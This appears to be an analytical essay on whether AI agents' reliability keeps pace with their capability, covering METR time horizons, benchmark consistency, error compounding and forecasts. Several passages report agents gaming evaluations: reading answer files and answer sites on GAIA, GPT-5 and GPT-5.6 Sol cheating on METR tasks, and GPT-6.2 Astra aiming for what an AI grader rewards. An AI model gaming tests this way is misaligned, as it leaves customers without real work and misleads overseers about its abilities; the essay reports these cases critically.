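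However, higher accuracy would by itself produce much of that rise. To allow for this, we can compare the actual disagreement between runs with the disagreement expected if an agent found every task equally hard. The actual disagreement is 66% of the expected amount for the agent with 22.0% accuracy, 60% for the one with 74.7%, and 41% and 46% for the two in between, which shows no trend. Rabanser and colleagues therefore seem to be right that agents on GAIA have not become steadier beyond what their higher accuracy brings, though users still benefit from that accuracy.

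Agents do better on the more structured tasks of τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's second attempt at the same task succeeds 93% of the time after a success, but only 26% of the time after a failure. The second figure is close to the 23% for Astra on ShellBench, so in both cases a second attempt won't fix most failures.

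The data have some weaknesses. The study used 26 τ-bench tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points. An agent with 80% accuracy fails the equivalent of only about five tasks, which is very little evidence about whether its confidence drops when it is wrong. The study used one harness per benchmark. The newest model it tested dates from May 2026, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

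The researchers also corrected two problems after publishing their first version. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task on which even one run differed from the rest. Agents could also cheat on GAIA. Each task's folder held a file with the answer, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. Princeton reports that the general trend stayed the same after the researchers made the corrections and added newer models, and that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

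### Could enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming to be certain. This suggests that developers need only keep raising accuracy and have no reason to measure reliability separately.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They agree that it holds at 100% accuracy but consider this irrelevant in practice, because today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether their failures are random or repeatable, and an agent that does well with a benchmark's wording can do badly when a customer phrases the same request differently.

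I think this reply works for an agent at 80% accuracy but is less convincing about the future.

 

Harder benchmarks keep scores low, but they don't make existing jobs harder. An airline that wants its refunds processed correctly needs a low enough error rate on refunds, which a model may reach well before it is 100% reliable. The objection therefore holds for practical purposes if reliability at a given job rises as models become more capable, even if it never becomes perfect. A good way to test this is to give very capable models very easy tasks.

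### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November 2026, researchers at Google tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts covering 20 basic skills (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models answer in a single turn, without tools or a harness, so the results apply to the models themselves rather than to agents.

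The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related questions. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can succeed at least once within a family. Family pass^4 measures whether it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and related questions. The five best models answer 96 to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt and reach 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they average 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

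Much of that drop comes from a small error rate compounding when someone needs several right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that occur at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Family pass^4 therefore shows how the 2 to 4% error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right, and doesn't reveal a second weakness.

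The differences between models are more informative. Kelly and colleagues highlight 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including flagship models and cheaper, faster ones. All 12 score at least 98.5% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 ranges from 18.6% to 92.4%. On these tasks, strong and weak models differ almost entirely in reliability. This supports the view that more capable models are more reliable, at least on easy tasks, although the study compares models sold at around the same time rather than successive generations.

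Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helps much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. These errors may come more from poor perception than from careless work.

Kelly and colleagues looked for simple questions that models get wrong, so the scores are not typical success rates for simple questions. Each family of questions started from a seed prompt, which qualified only if at least one of five panel models failed it at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also required "shock value", meaning that the failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. Most simple questions would not meet these conditions, so a model that scores 97% here probably does better on the simple questions people usually ask.

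*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), the post that launched Google's benchmark, claims significant progress over six months but gives no figures. The researchers' choice of prompts would produce some apparent progress even if models had not improved. They picked the seed prompts in May and June 2026 because a model of that time had failed them. In some cases the model had probably just been unlucky, and it would often do better on a second try. A newer model also has an advantage on questions chosen for an older model's weaknesses. To measure progress properly, Google would need a set of simple questions chosen without regard to which models fail them.

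### Everyday errands and research work

OpenAI's results on everyday tasks suggest rapid improvement. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 49.3% on a new internal test and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 80%. The gap to a perfect score shrank by about 60% in nine months.

OpenAI started from national surveys of how people spend their time and asked around 4,000 people what they would like an assistant to do. About 100 users then wrote tasks, along with the personal background they would give the model and the criteria for a good result. They had to show that they knew the subject, so someone who proposed a financial planning task, for example, needed several years' experience working with a financial adviser. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move, 90.4% on planning meals for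 a parent with newly diagnosed diabetes, and 98% on managing volunteers before a flood.

These are a company's results for its own models on its own test, and they are averages, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is in reliability. Astra's score is also well above the 62.5% it got under ShellBench's stricter grading.

A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes 80% of the time. This horizon has been growing on the tasks used by the evaluation group METR, but OpenAI's agents seem to have made much less progress on the company's own research tasks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that their 80% horizon on those tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. If he is right, OpenAI's newer models could not complete longer research tasks at that success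 rate than its older ones could.

The two results can both be true. The period Naam covers ends in July, before the release of Astra, so most of the improvement on everyday tasks could have come with that model. Research also differs from everyday tasks because the agent often has to work out what a good answer would look like.

A new model can also be more reliable in one respect and less in another. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that led Artificial Analysis' ranking for success in all five attempts, disappointed thezvi. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted and tends to aim for what an AI grader would reward. This is one commentator's impression, but a benchmark with clear questions and fixed answers would probably not reveal such a problem.

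### Why the measures disagree

Capability and reliability can move at different speeds even when an agent improves steadily. Imagine an agent that always solves the easier 60% of its tasks and gradually learns to do the harder 40%:

| Success on the harder tasks | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Half the time | 80% | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| Nine times in ten | 96% | 0.86 | 86% |

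In the first step, accuracy rises by 20 points but pass^4 barely moves, and outcome consistency falls sharply even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything. In the second step, accuracy rises by 16 points and pass^4 by almost 24. Someone who measured only the first step would conclude that reliability lags far behind capability, the opposite of what they would conclude from the second step alone.

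The GAIA results look like the first step, in which tasks move from "never" to "sometimes". The chance of succeeding after a failure rises from 14% for the agent with 34.7% accuracy to 44% for the agent with 74.7%, which suggests that the more accurate agent sometimes completes many tasks that the other never does. The best models on Humanity's First Exam are in the second step, since they no longer fail every time in any family.

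If agents go through the same steps on harder work, they will become reliable at each kind of task some time after they first become capable of it, and their reliability will always lag on the newest benchmarks. But the Princeton results are also consistent with agents never progressing beyond occasional success on open-ended tasks, where each run can go wrong in a different way. Running GPT-6 Astra and its successors five times each on the same 165 GAIA tasks would help show which is happening.

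## What do capability trends measure?

People who expect general AI soon often point to METR's chart of time horizons. Its best-known version shows the 50% horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time. Among the best models, this horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. Because a time horizon has no ceiling, unlike a benchmark score that can't rise above 100%, forecasters can draw a single line through many years of models and extend it.

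### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

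An agent then attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers check for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human time. If p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

When a task is as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each time the length doubles, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), fall by the same factor. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one.

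METR's first estimates of GPT-5's time horizon were 2 hours 17 minutes for tasks it completes 50% of the time and 25 minutes for tasks it completes 80% of the time, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. If the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles, these estimates imply a factor of about 1.8. GPT-5 would then complete about 64% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 36% of tasks twice as long.

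A model with a 50% horizon of about two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, about two-thirds of its failures were repeatable, which is close to the share for Astra on ShellBench.

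The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who would normally do the work already knows the code and might finish an "eight-hour task" in much less than a workday.

Time horizons partly measure reliability. In its original paper, METR attributes their growth mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use. A long task gives a model many chances to fail, so a model that makes fewer mistakes, or corrects more of them, will have a longer horizon even if it hasn't learned any new skill. Anyone who cites this trend as a reason to disregard unreliability is therefore relying partly on improved reliability.

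METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### The series so far

The values below come from several versions of METR's test, so small differences between them mean little. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

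| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 to 4 h |
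| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. The 80% horizon then rose to several hours with Mythos Preview, although METR had changed its tasks by then. METR considers the two trends very similar over the whole period, but the horizons can grow at different rates for months.

The most recent values are also the least certain. METR can find a model's limit only if some tasks are too hard for the model, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable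 with the tasks it then had.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The figure of a working week for Astra comes from this update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for that figure and for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

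Estimates of the doubling time depend on which years they cover. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks and found faster growth in the later years:

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | From 2019 | about 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days |
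| The Information, in Faisal, November 2026 | Up to recent models | 3.6 months |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent values by up to a fifth, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short.

Cheating can make far more difference than this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) already described many cases of GPT-5 cheating on tests. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours, if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, to over 270, if they counted as successes. At a doubling every four months, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress. METR considered neither figure robust. A run in which the model cheated is little evidence of whether it could do the work without cheating, but it still leaves a customer without the work they asked for.

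### What an extrapolation depends on

Forecasters extend the trend by counting the doublings between today's horizon and a chosen target. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7. The 80% horizon starts lower, at 4 hours for Mythos Preview according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, though other reports give 3 hours 6 minutes.

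| Target | Starting point | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 16 h | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Working year, 50% success | 16 h | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Working month, 80% success | 4 h | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |
| Working year, 80% success | 4 h | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |

Counting from early 2026, the dates run from spring 2027 to mid-2031. Starting from Astra's time horizon of one working week in September 2026, a 3.6-month doubling time gives spring 2027 for month-long tasks and spring 2028 for year-long tasks, similar to the fast 50% estimates.

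None of these targets is an accepted definition of general AI. Someone who defines it as completing month-long programming tasks half the time can expect it before someone who requires success on year-long tasks 80% of the time, even if the two agree on every measurement. The difference is 22 months if horizons double every four months, and 39 months if they double every seven. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about general AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

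The extrapolation also depends on growth staying exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it sees no sign of a slowdown. But a trend that will eventually level off can look exponential in its early years, so a good fit so far doesn't show how long the growth will last.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus raises a more basic objection, that human working time is the wrong scale for difficulty. One METR task, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts almost 24 hours. Some work takes people a long time because it is intricate, and some because there is a lot of it. METR tries to exclude the second kind, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That removes the easiest way to inflate a horizon, but tasks that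 take a person equally long can still differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

### Combining many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, measures progress using benchmark scores rather than human time. Epoch assumes that each model has an overall capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit all the published scores. The index can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models connect their benchmarks.

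Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A single score also hides uneven abilities. Astra leads on mathematics with 170 but scores 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

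Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Using its own version of the index, OpenAI estimates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles for about every five points. The two rates imply doubling times of about 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the conversion comes from METR's own results and both measures rely heavily on tasks with clear right answers.

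Progress may be speeding up further inside AI companies. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Their main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

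Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The acceleration also depends on models the public can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts METR's conclusion but notes that results from the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos followed by growth at the old rate.

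### Exhausted benchmarks and changing harnesses

Models now saturate individual benchmarks very quickly. In July 2025, Epoch introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 98%, on a version that Epoch had since corrected. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. A test can't measure further progress once models solve nearly all of it, which is one reason METR and Epoch combine many tests.

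Astra scored 99.9% in the harness that preserves its hidden reasoning, 37 points higher than without it. That difference is larger than the 33 points between Opus 5 and Astra. A line drawn from 0.5% in March through 30% in July to 99.9% in September would therefore reflect improvements in both models and harnesses. According to Live Science, Astra also used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average.

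The standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all work under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do in the kind of software a company would presumably want to use it in. Progress in harnesses also matters to how near general AI is, since people use the model and harness together. But a better harness may bring a one-time gain that forecasters shouldn't extrapolate. METR's series has some of the same ambiguity, because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model before the main test.

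### Do the trends carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges. A program can score every task, so few of them require judgments of value. Agents never have to coordinate or compete with other agents and seldom have to ration a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original set.

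Code can pass its tests and still not be ready to use. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found that none of the passing submissions they examined were ready to add to the project. Common faults included missing documentation and too few new tests. In a 2026 follow-up, maintainers reviewed changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of them. A rejected change may still be useful after a few minutes' repair, but someone has to find and fix the faults.

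METR has also measured whether AI saves experienced programmers time. In early 2025 it had 16 open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR's February 2026 follow-up instead suggested that AI saved developers time, but it was inconclusive. Developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study, so METR believes the results understate the benefit. By late 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its best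 internal model were reporting that they were about 12 times as productive. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such self-reports, although results with an early-2025 model are little evidence of how much a late-2026 model can help.

On newer tests of open-ended work, agents make real but limited progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, then calculated the budget up to which an AI agent would be better value. This budget ranged from $0 to $3,300 across six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

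Judgment is still a weakness in the latest models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models, two of which had the highest ECI scores, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

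Defenders of the trend can accept all of this, because performance can be lower and still grow at the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other kinds of work, using less robust data, and found that horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks but grew at similar rates. Naam calculates that an 80% horizon estimated from ECI scores is 33 times the one OpenAI's agents achieve on the company's own research tasks. That is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, real work trails the tests by only about 20 months.

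But the rates are not always similar. In the same METR comparison, Tesla's self-driving software improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year. Naam argues that agents' performance on real research work is also falling further behind their performance on tests. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. He says OpenAI's grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

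OpenAI's figures support both sides, depending on the success rate. Between March and autumn 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to those figures gives a rough estimate of the horizons:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
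| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's estimates. The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam claims. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern resembles the one from o3 to Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks. In both cases, agents could do much longer tasks some of the time before they became much more reliable on short ones.

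OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a shift toward harder jobs could hide a lot of progress. Unclear or impossible requests also affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% one. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 56% to reach 50%. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for such requests and for faulty tools, and he says changing the allowance doesn't alter his conclusions much.

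## How do small error rates limit long tasks?

If one wrong step ruins a job, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail about half of 69-step jobs. This is the simplest explanation for why agents can do long tasks some of the time well before they can do them dependably. The same arithmetic predicts how fast failures should shrink if time horizons keep growing.

### Errors that multiply

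Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, a mistake on one step doesn't affect the next, and the agent never corrects a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest job it can complete at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
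|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of the task an agent can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% on single questions gains less than one percentage point, but it can complete ten times as many steps.

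Sinha and colleagues then tested whether errors are independent, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. If its error rate had been constant, it would have exceeded 4.5% on every step, including the first, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

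The model became less accurate partly because the text it had to work from kept growing, and partly because of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced its earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, and the larger the share of wrong answers, the less accurate it was on the 100th turn. Much bigger models coped well with a long history but not with one full of errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many errors another error is a likely continuation.

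Models that reason before they answer didn't have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were equally accurate on the 100th turn whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 additions. These are 2025 models, though, and a one-line program could do the sums perfectly. Sinha and colleagues consider success at this task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

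### Errors in real agent runs

In real work, mistakes still come in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. For the software engineering and computer-use runs, they used labels that marked each step as right or wrong:

| | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
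|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because an agent in a difficult part of a task will make several mistakes even if none causes another. Sinha and colleagues could show cause and effect because they planted the errors themselves. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges decide which mistakes were consequences of earlier ones. By the judges' count, the share of such mistakes rose from 42% in the first third of a run to 61% in the last third, although two judges agreed only moderately about which mistakes qualified.

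Reasoning stopped self-conditioning in the addition task, but errors still cluster in agents whose models can reason, because an agent's mistakes can spread beyond the transcript. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong ID can persist in a table, a piece of code or a plan that later steps treat as correct. The final result may then be internally consistent but wrong.

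Clustering makes bad runs worse, but it also leaves more runs without any mistakes. With the software engineering rates above, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong on average. If those errors occurred independently, 25% of 28-step runs (the average length in that part of the study) would contain none. Because they cluster, about 42% would. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, similarly concludes that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong. It calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law.

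### A half-life for agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, with minutes of human work in place of steps. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. If T is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task:

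chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon has an even chance of finishing a day's work, so its chance of finishing a two-day task by doing a day's work twice is only one in four.

In this model, the horizon at success rate s is always ln(s)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own, even though it has one adjustable number per AI model instead of two.

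The horizons METR has published since then allow another test. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 20 min | 1 h 32 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 min | 2 h 17 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
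| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 6 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |
| Ord's model | | | 0.32 |

Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noisy data. Noise alone should put some models above 0.32, but all five are below it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which also puts the ratio at 0.25 or less.

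The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but the hard tasks lower its overall success rate even when they are short, while the easy ones raise it even when they are long.

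Repeated runs support this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when an AI attempted one of METR's tasks several times, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases. If its chance of success had depended only on the length of the task, that figure would have been about 60%.

### Do agents fail less as they go on?

Ord himself no longer assumes a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted a new analysis that used the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall over time. For every model, the best fit had a falling rate. If that is right, an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

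However, a falling failure rate is hard to tell apart from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Agents that get through the first hour mostly have easy tasks, so they would fail less often in the second hour even if the risk on each task stayed the same. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is no more than a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, a mixture of constant failure rates could have produced the curve. Tasks on which the failure rate rises could also have produced it, so the curve alone can't show whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

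Running each task twice can help show whether a model's failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In METR's data, succeeding twice at the shorter task is usually more likely. Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five best models in METR's older dataset, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer dataset, the evidence for a rising rate depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

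Even the stronger result has two possible explanations. Mistakes may accumulate during a task, or a task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI. Telling these explanations apart would require testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

### What is the 99% horizon?

These uncertainties matter most at high success rates. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time can probably complete only tasks of a few minutes 99% of the time, but how few depends heavily on the curve. For Mythos Preview, taking its 50% horizon to be exactly 16 hours:

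| Method | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Ord's 2025 model, from the 50% horizon | 14 minutes |
| Ord's 2025 model, from the 80% horizon | 8 minutes |
| Logistic curve through both horizons | 4 minutes |
| Weibull curve through both horizons | 2 minutes |

The first two rows should agree, but they don't because the model doesn't fit. The starting figures are also uncertain. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the first estimate would rise to 28 minutes, but the logistic estimate would fall to under a minute. With the four-hour 80% horizon Naam uses, the logistic estimate would be 10 minutes.

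The curves can differ even more when researchers fit them to all of METR's results instead of these two points. According to Ord, the Weibull curve then gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic one, and the data don't show which curve is better. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

Most of the estimates also fall in the range where task length predicts difficulty least well. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on some two-minute tasks may therefore do the same on many half-hour tasks. Its failures in this range will depend more on the kind of task than on its length.

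### Reliability as delayed capability

If Ord's 2025 model is roughly right, an agent with a longer time horizon also fails less often on tasks of a fixed length. Its chance of failing a task of length t is 1 − 2^(−t/T), where T is its time horizon. When t is much shorter than T, this is close to 0.69 × t/T, so doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate. An agent would fail 4.2% of one-hour tasks with a 16-hour horizon, 2.1% with a 32-hour horizon, and 1.1% with a 64-hour horizon.

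Cutting failures by a factor of ten takes log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings. That is about 13 months if horizons double every four months, and 23 months if they double every seven. The same reasoning shows how long after reaching 50% success on tasks of a given length agents should reach higher success rates:

| Success rate | Doublings after reaching 50% | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
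|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |

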